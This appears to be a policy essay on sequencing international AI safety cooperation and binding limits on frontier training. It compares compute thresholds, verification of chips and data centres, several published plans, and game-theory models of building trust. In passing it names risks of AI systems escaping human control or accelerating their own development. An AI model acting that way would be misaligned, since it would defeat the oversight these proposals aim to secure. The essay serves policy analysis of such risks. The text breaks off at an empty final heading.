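# Whether AI safety cooperation between states should come before binding limits on frontier development

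## The arrangements, the limits and the possible orders

Companies in the United States and China do most frontier training, which is the training of the most capable current general-purpose AI models, on thousands of specialised chips. Many researchers expect these models to bring dangers that cross borders, such as large-scale cyberattacks, help for people who want to build biological weapons and, later, systems that nobody can control. Governments can respond together by sharing work on AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. They can also accept binding limits, which are legal obligations not to train, or not to train above a stated level, unless a developer meets set conditions.

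People who want both safety cooperation and binding limits disagree about which should come first. States give up little by starting with shared safety work, but frontier training continues in the meantime. If they start with limits, they must ask each other to give up far more before they have much reason to trust each other.

### Cooperative arrangements

In a cooperative arrangement, the parties work together but each remains free to develop AI as it likes. They may run joint tests, exchange information, or share access to compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models).

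In joint testing, two or more governments' bodies evaluate the same AI model or use the same agreed method. Most of these bodies are AI safety institutes, which are government offices that test advanced models, though several institutes have since changed their names. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published exercises by the institutes' international network, the latest from July 2025. Bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran that one (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. In Singapore's strand, two models carried out tasks with software tools in nine languages, and two other models and human annotators judged whether they had behaved safely. The institutes withheld the models' names and focused more on how to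 run such tests than on the scores. That focus made sense because the judging models disagreed with the human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and a limit that depended on what a model can do would need more reliable measurements.

Information exchange can be as simple as regular meetings between officials. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October, provides for regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. More sensitive reporting is to go through Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes both countries. Between rivals, such an exchange would be a confidence-building measure, which is a step that aims to reduce mistrust without limiting anyone's capabilities, such as a hotline,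 a visit or a data exchange. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly to include voluntary restrictions.

Canada and Britain also share access to compute. Under the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, issued by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the British institute shares its priority allocation on the UK AI Research Resource, a national computing facility, with its Canadian counterpart for joint research. An earlier memorandum between the two governments, DSIT's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), is by its own terms not legally binding and creates no financial obligations. Such sharing carries a risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that common infrastructure for safety research, such as general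 software packages, could also help developers advance frontier capabilities.

A government can stop cooperating as easily as it began. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the Trump administration temporarily blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's institute early access to their models, and lifted the block in October 2026.

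### Binding limits

The simplest limit to write down is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies to a training run. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A run's total is roughly the number of chips times the speed at which they work times the length of the run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting any run above 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to work towards AI far beyond human ability. Their threshold is low by current standards. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight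 published proposals and found that four would make training illegal above a set level. Those levels run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range.

Licensing before training leaves more to judgement, because an authority decides case by case whether a developer may start a run. The MIRI draft requires this approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and requires monitoring during them. The authority can tighten its conditions in response to new evidence without a new treaty, but the parties must first agree on who sits on the authority.

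A full pause stops all work that moves the frontier forward. The MIRI draft as a whole is an example. It caps the size of training runs and restricts research into better algorithms, while letting people go on using existing models. It would stay in force until AI development can proceed safely, potentially for decades. The restriction on research makes it a full pause. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on compute alone would not stop progress, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

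### Why a state may refuse a limit it wants

No state gains from an AI system that escapes all control. But AI also brings real benefits, and, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts it, "states don't wish to fall behind their rivals". The benefits and the rivalry are enough to block a limit that every state would like to see in force.

Suppose a state most prefers a limit that everyone keeps. Its second choice is no limit, with every state training frontier systems and all bearing the risk. The worst outcome for it is a breakout, in which a rival secretly breaks the limit and pulls ahead while the state complies. If the state values these outcomes at 10, 4 and −20 (invented numbers), it does better by signing and complying than under no limit only if it thinks the rival is more than 80% likely to comply too, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. The rival reasons the same way, and each has grounds to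 suspect that the other's doubts will lead it to cheat first.

Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, makes signing easier because it gives the state better grounds for confidence. A long response window also makes signing easier. The window is the time a party has to answer a breakout before it loses its position. If the state could restart its own training soon enough to raise the worst outcome from −20 to −5, it would need only 60% confidence to sign. The window may be short for the leading powers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

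All this assumes that a state prefers mutual restraint. A government may instead prefer to train in secret while everyone else holds back. Assurance about its rival's behaviour would not change that government's mind; only penalties or rewards could. Finke assumes that the signatories cannot shut down each other's data centres, and expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations. How much shared safety work could achieve therefore depends heavily on which of these preferences Washington and Beijing, whose officials now talk to each other about AI, actually have.

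### Defining and checking a limit on training

The chips used to train AI models also run them for customers and have other uses in science and industry, so an inspector who finds a data center full of them learns little about what the owner is doing. Monitoring under the MIRI draft would therefore start by distinguishing the training of new models from the use of existing ones. Shoker and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in military AI, where possession of a general-purpose model does not show what a state intends to do with it.

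The boundaries of training are unclear. Developers first train a model on a large body of data, then refine it in post-training, which often takes much less compute. They can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects substantial danger to come from these later stages, which a cap on large initial runs does not cover. It still focuses on the initial runs, arguing that a cap on them could be easier to agree on and check, even where trust is low.

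Better algorithms also weaken a compute threshold over time. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given result halves every year (again an invented rate). After three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what once took 8 × 10^24, and a model that the threshold originally prohibited can now be trained legally. To keep covering the same capabilities, the parties would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, and inspectors would have to find smaller facilities each time.

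Koopmanschap and Barten worked out when a site becomes too small for this search to find, measuring size in H100s, a common Nvidia chip. A site with the power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plant that satellites can pick out. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre container. These figures assume no concealment. If a state actively hid its facilities, they would not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They admit that the satellite figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well see more. They also think that watching known chips and tracking new ones would remain much more reliable than this search as the threshold falls, because so few firms make advanced chips and inspectors can cut the power to a site as a last resort.

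*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a less hopeful assessment. It finds that the proposals for international control depend on tools that do not yet exist at the standard governance requires, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. The two assessments are largely compatible, because inspectors with physical access could enforce a crude limit now, and the missing tools would make enforcement cheaper and less intrusive. If a state refused to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, enforcement there would have to wait for those tools.

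### Four orders

Governments could take up the arrangements and the limits in four orders. Each order has advocates, and each is the best choice only if a particular causal claim is true.

States that put **cooperation first** begin with testing, exchange or shared compute and negotiate limits later. The usual legal form is the framework convention, a treaty that sets up research, reporting and meetings and leaves limits to later protocols. This order is best only if the shared work leads states to accept a limit they would otherwise have refused, delayed or weakened. It might do so by building trust, producing tools for checking compliance, or giving governments a shared understanding of the danger. Shoker and colleagues, again writing about military AI, think states are very unlikely to commit to new rules without a shared scientific baseline. The gain must also come before falling compute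 needs make the limit too hard to check, and the meetings must not become a substitute for the limit. Even where cooperation came before limits, it may not have caused them, because governments that trust each other, as Britain and Canada do, cooperate readily and may accept limits for the same reason.

Under a **limits-first** order, states agree on a threshold, a licence or a pause and organise shared work around it. Supporters argue that delay does more damage than mistrust, because states that suspect one another will still accept a limit if inspection can stand in for trust, while a limit that is feasible now will not stay feasible. Scher and colleagues, for example, argue that the longer states wait, the more likely it becomes that AI will speed up its own development, that chips will spread and that production will move beyond the few firms that now control it, and that some of these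 changes would rule out reliable monitoring. However, if inspection cannot stand in for trust, this order produces no agreement and the time spent on it is lost.

**States could negotiate cooperation and limits together**, accepting a limit in return for compute, technology or a share of the benefits. The benefits must be large enough to persuade states that would otherwise refuse the limit, and suppliers must be able to cut off a state that cheats. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) predicts that sharing AI resources will attract countries that are not at the forefront. It mentions a larger share of the world market as an inducement for the leaders, but this seems weaker because they can pursue customers without a treaty. A combined agreement also gives negotiators more to disagree about.

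**Parallel national measures.** Each state regulates its own developers and has no obligations to the others. The argument for this arrangement is that fear of accidents, public pressure or other domestic reasons will lead each government to restrain its companies whatever its rivals do, or that countries will copy one another's rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pointed to rules or official bodies in the United States, China, the European Union and Britain, and expected international institutions to grow from them step by step. But a government can withdraw its own measures without anyone else's agreement. The American rules rested largely on Executive Order 14110, which used a compute threshold, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A newer American framework for testing models' hacking abilities, described by Stanciuc (2026) in *US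 finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, is voluntary and so limits nobody. If governments hold back because they fear a rival's breakout, parallel measures will stay weak in the countries where frontier training takes place.

### Signing, complying and lasting

An order can "work" in the sense that states sign a limit, that they comply with it, or that the agreement lasts. Different evidence is relevant to each.

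The most direct evidence about what states would sign is the record of what governments have accepted on AI and the history of how earlier treaties came about. Formal models of bargaining help explain why a small first step might lead to a larger one or replace it. Experiments can test whether people in simplified settings behave as the models predict.

Assessing compliance requires inspection records, studies of verification, and statistical comparisons between states inside and outside a treaty. High compliance may mean little, because governments often agree to what they already intended to do, and undemanding agreements are hard to break. Neither side can violate the British–Canadian compute memorandum, for example, because it doesn't oblige them to do anything.

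The evidence on whether an arrangement will last comes from what happened to earlier treaties when circumstances changed, and from their clauses on withdrawal and amendment. Finke reviewed a group of arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies when the treaty as a whole should end. They mostly set out how a single state may leave. Most proposed limits on AI would eventually let training resume, so a limit also needs a relaxation condition, a stated condition under which the parties loosen it.

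A clause that helps with one of the three can hurt another. Finke recommends that signatories give four months' notice before withdrawing. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so signatories could leave soon enough to stay ahead of an outsider that starts to build. Most of the 86 international agreements Finke uses for comparison require longer notice. An easy exit should make governments more willing to sign, and perhaps less tempted to cheat, but it also lets the agreement collapse within months.

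## What published plans put first

Most published plans for governing frontier training contain both shared safety work and binding limits, and several would lead to similar arrangements. They differ on what must happen before the first limit applies. Some would delay limits until there are inspection tools or clear evidence of danger, while others would not wait, on the grounds that delay is itself dangerous.

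### Cooperation first

The MIRI draft agreement would halt frontier training. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues also describe a slow, six-stage route to the halt, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

In stage one, the American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI and promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both governments start to track chips, share some information about AI developments and fund early research on verification. In stage two, they open secure channels between senior officials and give each other confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential systems. These cover each system's purpose and abilities and the location and capacity of the data centres, but leave out algorithms and weights (the learned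 numbers that make up a model). Each government also notifies the other before large training runs, and other countries start making voluntary disclosures.

Negotiations over limits begin in stage three, while the two governments test methods for checking how chips are used. The full agreement, with its thresholds of 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, takes effect in stage four and requires chips to be gathered into monitored sites. In the last two stages, countries first work on making superintelligence safe, then build it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

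The scenario builds up to the halt in stages for two reasons. Arms control agreements have historically grown this way, and governments can take the early steps now, although the political will for a halt does not exist. In the scenario, governments take the harder steps as that will grows. The early stages do little to persuade leaders, who accept the halt because they have come to fear superintelligence. By then, the earlier work has given them tested inspection methods and officials who know each other. The scenario has no dates and no criteria for moving from one stage to the next, so the two governments could exchange yearly reports indefinitely while training continues.

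Elsewhere in the same paper, Scher and colleagues argue against this kind of waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and because delay gives governments time to build secret facilities.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would prepare for a slowdown without committing anyone to it. Its 2026 report responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from that July signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They believe companies are close to fully automating AI research, with AI systems designing and running the experiments, and that this would be dangerous. The letter belongs with the cooperation-first plans because it requests tools and leaves the decision to use them for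 later, though its wording would fit many policies. IFP found empirical support for the claim that full automation is near, though with much uncertainty. It thought the case for serious risk, and for pacing as the answer, rested more on qualitative argument.

IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, write guidelines now on which kinds of automated research are too risky and at what point. If a developer crossed one of these thresholds, the government would consider steering researchers and compute away from that work and towards safety research, society's defences or wider use of existing models. In IFP's examples, a threshold might be a model finding an efficient way to break a major encryption system, or a run of incidents in which misbehaving models cause more than a stated amount of harm.

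Meanwhile CAISI and industry would build test sites for verification equipment and eventually a whole data centre that outsiders can check. American and Chinese officials would use their new dialogue on AI to harmonise guidelines and discuss which verification technologies to use and where. Other countries with AI institutes would work on the same subjects. IFP chose measures that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be small, since slowing AI could delay economic growth and new medicines. It doesn't think the automation of research justifies a slowdown yet.

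The plan depends heavily on its trigger. If dangerous abilities appear with little warning, a government may not learn that a developer has crossed a threshold until the model exists. IFP asks how long policymakers would have to make a decision if progress stays exponential, but does not answer the question. It proposes getting better information, including through fuller disclosure by companies and CAISI staff stationed inside them.

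IFP also proposes to gain time by extending the American lead over China, which it puts at about eight months. Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and measures against the copying and theft of American models, might in the best case stretch the lead beyond two years. IFP counts this as leverage in negotiations, but Beijing could just as easily conclude that the safety talks are meant to keep it behind. Foreign governments may also trust the verification tools less if Washington helped to build them. IFP acknowledges this but considers speed more important than international buy-in, which is risky because the plan is meant to have tools ready that both sides will accept.

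### Limits first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would require its parties to prevent the development of superintelligence within their borders. They would also have to refrain from anything that materially advances towards it, because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. Some AI infrastructure could continue under international supervision, but only parties could own or operate it, so a state that stayed out would lose access to AI that members still had.

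*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2024), also begins with a prohibition. It proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years, building international institutions that keep the prohibition stable, and only then developing powerful AI under human control. Two public appeals followed in 2025. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. These conditions for lifting the prohibition are vague. By October 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about AI, which is far less than either appeal called for.

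Scher and colleagues explain why the limit must come before the danger is visible. Once a developer has trained a model that can cause catastrophic harm simply by running, governments must control how people use it as well as how companies train its successors. This control requires more invasive inspection than a limit on training alone.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the threshold. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, which would shrink the smallest data centre that inspectors must watch to a twenty-seventh of its size in three years. IFP thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would shrink it at least a thousandfold over the same period. A single invention can also bring a larger drop than an average year of progress.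 The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold by one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They say they dislike restricting research but consider it necessary.

Their halt could end once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has a multi-year record of success and experts agree that its methods work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They leave the exact conditions open to debate.

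The obvious objection to such a limit is that neither leading government wants one. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks enforceable, mutually binding agreements are probably impossible for now, and warns against starting with unrealistically high goals. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. They answer that leaders would act if they understood the danger, because even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade them. Perhaps it should, but the whole plan then depends on leaders changing their minds, which no treaty clause can make them do.

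Critics also fear that a halt would give governments dangerous powers, since it requires them to monitor chips, training and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They expect a private company to build superintelligence by default, which could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This reply works only if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. Readers who doubt either will think a halt would certainly reduce liberty in order to prevent a loss of liberty that may never happen.

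A third objection comes from people who also fear superintelligence. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, which outlines a rival proposal, says that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement may not last as long as it needs to. They still think it wise to prepare for a long halt, because a five-year pause, for example, might not be enough to solve alignment, and leaders can always shorten a long one.

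### One bargain over limits and benefits

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes wise decisions while other countries pursue their own interests. It centres on a deal between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the deal as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors.

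Under Plan A, the two governments first declare what compute they have. The whole world then pauses new training runs, though companies may keep running existing models. After a long negotiation, training resumes under a joint regime. The plan therefore puts a strict limit near the beginning, as people who favor limits first want, and loosens it once the rest of the agreement is in place.

*Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) explains how the bargain would work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Alexander wrote some of the plan's text but is not a listed author. The governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few factories can make them. They would find existing chips through customer records and the size and electricity use of large data centres. All these chips would then go to licensed sites where each government's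 auditors can inspect the other's work. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would be ready in one to two years.

Within each country, the rules would resemble ordinary industrial licensing. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell.

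Frontier companies would also have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, without releasing the weights. Each government could then see what the other's companies were doing and object. The two governments would set a ceiling on model capabilities and raise it together. In the story, they raise it quickly in the early 2030s and hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. They spend years using systems at that level for safety research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

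To make this progress reversible, the governments place new data centres within the rival's reach, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips first. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Under this arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction after the nuclear doctrine, neither side could leave the deal and keep the compute it had built up under it.

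According to the plan, China would agree because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. The United States would agree because it had seen that it could not control the technology while the race went on. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

Alexander gives three reasons for letting training resume. First, treaties can be short-lived. The two START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades between them, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years. Second, the AI Futures Project calculates that a government secretly using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so a longer deal gives it time to succeed. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university's hardware can train a dangerous model, inspectors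 have no practical way to find every violator. The plan describes the choice between its approach and a longer halt as close. The halt would be preferable if the deal were expected to be stable and if training more capable systems early on did little for safety.

Their critics have found several weaknesses, the most damaging of which concerns how the governments would make joint decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan explains in detail how the governments would see each other's research and destroy each other's compute, but says very little about how they would settle a dispute over what to prohibit. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that learn while in use. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. A government might hesitate to give a rival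 power over its economy if disputes are settled this way. But any voting rule that Washington liked would tend to put off Beijing, and vice versa.

Replying in the comments, a member of the plan's team welcomed better suggestions and argued that even this loose arrangement would be better than the current situation. It may be, but only if governments are willing to sign it, and the critic answered that the lack of structure would itself make them less willing.

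The data centres abroad raise a second problem. Radar can show whether missiles are in the air during a nuclear crisis, but officials in an AI crisis would depend on experts who often disagree, so a government might destroy the chips over a false alarm or for some unrelated advantage. China, for example, could gain from mutual destruction if its economy relied less on AI than America's did. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that valuable, exposed sites invite seizure or sabotage, because their owner must use them before losing them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts much of this. He argues that building up data centres during the deal makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious worry and both verification and the destruction mechanism are reliable.

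China may also see no need for a deal. It leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, and may not believe that an eight-month lag in AI will ruin it. Defenders of the plan replied that whichever country is behind has more reason to sign, so the United States would want a deal more if China caught up. But both countries have to be willing at the same time. The country in front needs a different reason to sign, fear of losing control of its own AI systems, and the plan largely assumes that the American government will feel that fear. The plan itself predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

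The critics point out that in an economy that runs on AI, governments able to inspect the chips could read most of what people ask AI systems. The plan's team replied that the deal would still work if it allowed far more private use than they had proposed. Other readers want the plan to be stricter. One argued in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement that publishing algorithms will help someone find a method that needs few chips, and that inspecting data centres would then not help. Kokotajlo said he was open to tighter controls if there were the political will for them, but worried that limiting what researchers may say would leave the public less able to judge the risks.

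Other plans use access to chips as an incentive for states to regulate AI. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* starts with national rules. Developers would assess risks and obtain approval in advance, and data centres would report how customers use them. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, would then monitor and align the national regimes. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to states without an approved regime. Finally, a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training itself. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is similar. The United States and its allies would regulate their own developers, share the benefits with states that accept the same rules, and withhold chips from those that refuse.

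*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield and colleagues, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies more on auditors. Developers could train above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause a project whose risks it found unacceptable. Developers would have to submit to audits from the start, but a halt would depend on what the auditors found, so the institutes' testing would be part of the limit itself.

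A threat to withhold chips persuades only a state that cannot get them elsewhere. IFP's figures suggest that the threat is weaker than the American and allied lead in chip production would imply. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but have access to only about ten times as much. American approvals, smuggling, loosely supervised factories and foreign cloud services account for the difference. The White House has asserted that a Chinese company trained Kimi K3, which IFP calls the best current Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. Belfield's plan and O'Keefe's would need to close these gaps before the promise of chips could persuade Beijing to accept a limit.

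Sheehan thinks American officials should refuse if China offers more safety in return for looser chip controls, because safety is a hard and changing problem that nobody solves as a half-hearted concession. This is convincing for research and testing, which need sustained effort. It applies less to a compute threshold, because a state can comply grudgingly and inspectors need only check that it does.

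### Parallel national measures

Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each country would develop AI and reduce its risks, whatever the other does, because it considers both essential to its own security. Talks between governments and unofficial meetings between experts would help each side do this better, and he treats binding agreements as a bonus.

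The exchanges would centre on how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control. This is delicate because a good test for an ability can come close to instructions for building it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's compulsory registration and testing, which he believes has not dramatically slowed innovation there, though he would not copy it.

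He doesn't expect the talks to create trust. If Chinese officials claim to test for some risk, their American counterparts can't take their word for it. But detailed discussion will often reveal whether the Chinese officials have thought seriously about the problem. Without any such contact, each government will assume the other has abandoned safety to win, and will be tempted to do the same.

Domestic limits do more harm to a country's competitive position when a rival is close behind. IFP warns that rules binding only American companies may put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Sheehan admits that his approach might well prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. He says governments would then have to adapt quickly, but doesn't say what they would adapt to. By then, his approach would have given them experienced officials and some shared testing methods, but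 no way to check compliance with a limit on training.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, starts with companies rather than states. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. This first step resembles Sheehan's parallel measures, but with companies instead of states. However, a company can reverse its commitment, and neither that commitment nor an informal understanding on pace is a binding limit.

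### The conditions for moving on

The plans differ most clearly in their conditions for moving to the next step. Some conditions are explicit, and others follow from how the plan is supposed to work.

| Plan | First step | First binding limit | What must be true before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's staged scenario (Scher and colleagues) | US–China declaration, information sharing, research on verification | Stage four: no runs above 10^24 FLOP, approval from 10^22 | Leaders want a halt, and pilot checks on chip use work |
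| IFP | Guidelines, verification tools, talks with China | None scheduled | Automated AI research crosses a risk threshold set in advance |
| *A Narrow Path* | Prohibition on superintelligence for 20 years | The same | Institutions can keep the prohibition stable |
| Red Lines call and superintelligence statement | International prohibitions | The same | For the statement: scientific consensus on safety and public support |
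| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | US and China declare their compute | Pause on new training | Each side can audit nearly all of the other's chips |
| Belfield's institutions (*Domestic frontier AI regulation*) | National rules for developers | National approval before training, later backed by access to chips | Suppliers can cut off states without approved rules |
| *Chips for Peace* | Rules among the US and its allies | Those rules, in each member state | Outsiders need the allies' chips |
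| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Compute threshold with compulsory audits | The same, with a pause if auditors find unacceptable risk | Audits can identify unacceptable risk |
| AI safety in parallel (Sheehan) | National measures and an official dialogue | None planned between the countries | Both governments come to want a binding agreement |
| Amodei's three steps | Outside evaluators inside companies | None specified | Rival companies, then governments, join in |

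Governments can meet some of these conditions by spending money. For example, engineers can build a trial data centre and attack it to test whether its monitoring works. But nobody can schedule when leaders in Washington and Beijing will come to fear the technology more than they fear each other. The MIRI scenario and Sheehan's approach both require something like that change first, and Plan A does too, though less explicitly.

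## Theory and experiments on starting with small steps

The cooperation-first plans depend on small early steps making leaders more willing to take larger ones. Political scientists and economists have modelled when this works and tested some of the models on students playing for money. The main obstacle in the models is that a state does not know whether its rival prefers mutual restraint or would rather race while others hold back. A small step makes a larger one possible if these two types of rival would respond to it differently.

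### Learning what a rival wants

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, calls the first rival trustworthy and the second untrustworthy. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They do so through costly signals, actions that an untrustworthy player would rather avoid.

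Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain the two-round form of Kydd's model. Each state knows whether it is trustworthy itself but can only estimate whether the other is. In the first round, both choose whether to cooperate on something fairly minor. Each sees what the other did, revises its estimate, and chooses again with more at stake. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states lose equally if they cooperate and the other side doesn't. But only an untrustworthy state gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, so when it cooperates it gives up an opportunity that a trustworthy state never wanted. Therefore, however low trust is at the start, there is a size of first step that a trustworthy state will risk and an untrustworthy one will refuse.

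If the step is too small, an untrustworthy state will also cooperate so that it can exploit its partner later. If it is too large, even trustworthy states won't risk it. Offensive realists, scholars who think states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that there is often a suitable size in between.

### A worked example

Suppose a full limit on training is worth 4 to a trustworthy state if both it and its rival restrain themselves, 3 if it alone races, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone restrains itself. An untrustworthy rival always races once the full limit applies. If p is the chance that the rival is trustworthy, restraint is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only if p is at least 2/3.

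At even odds that its rival is trustworthy, restraint is worth 2 to the state and racing is worth 2.5, so it refuses the limit. Suppose the two states can first take a smaller step, such as admitting foreign inspectors to one large data centre. All trustworthy states take the step, and untrustworthy ones take it with probability q. Of 100 possible rivals, 50 are trustworthy and take it, and 50q are untrustworthy and take it. The chance that a rival who takes the step is trustworthy is therefore 50/(50 + 50q), or 1/(1 + q). This reaches the required 2/3 only if q is at most 1/2. If q is 0.8, confidence rises to 56% and the state still refuses the limit. If q is 1, every rival takes the step and confidence stays at 50%.

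When trust is lower, the test must be more demanding. A state that sees a one-in-four chance that its rival is trustworthy needs a step that at most one untrustworthy rival in six would pass. Several weak steps can sometimes replace a strong one. If an untrustworthy rival passes each of two steps with probability 0.7, and the results are independent, it passes both with probability 0.49, which is just low enough for a state that starts at even odds. But the results probably aren't independent, because a government prepared to deceive inspectors once is likely to be prepared to do so again.

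The example also shows how large the first step should be. Suppose the step has the same payoffs as the full limit, multiplied by a fraction s. Suppose also that an untrustworthy state gets 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, with its other payoffs unchanged. If either state refuses the step, both race afterwards. Over both rounds, a trustworthy state gets 4ps + 2 + 2p from taking the step and (2 + p)s + 2 from refusing it. An untrustworthy state gets 3ps + 2 + 2p from taking it and (2 + 2p)s + 2 from refusing. If s lies between 2p/(2 − p) and 2p/(2 − 3p), only a trustworthy state does better by taking the step than by refusing it.

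| Initial chance that the rival is trustworthy | Smallest step that an untrustworthy state refuses | Largest step that a trustworthy state takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 67% of the full limit | The full limit |
| 1 in 4 | 29% | 40% |
| 1 in 10 | 10.5% | 11.8% |

Every row has a suitable step, as Kydd's argument implies. But when trust is low, the range of suitable steps is so narrow that two governments could easily miss it, since neither knows the other's payoffs.

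Much of present cooperation on AI is close to q = 1, because a government that plans to train in secret loses nothing by attending talks or by joining a test of models whose names the institutes withhold. Such work may still produce useful methods and contacts, but it gives governments no reason to revise their view of each other's intentions. Declaring every large data centre and letting outsiders check the list would be more informative, because it would make later cheating harder. By this reasoning, the pilot checks on chip use in the third stage of the MIRI scenario would build more trust than the joint declaration in its first stage.

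### Raising the stakes in stages

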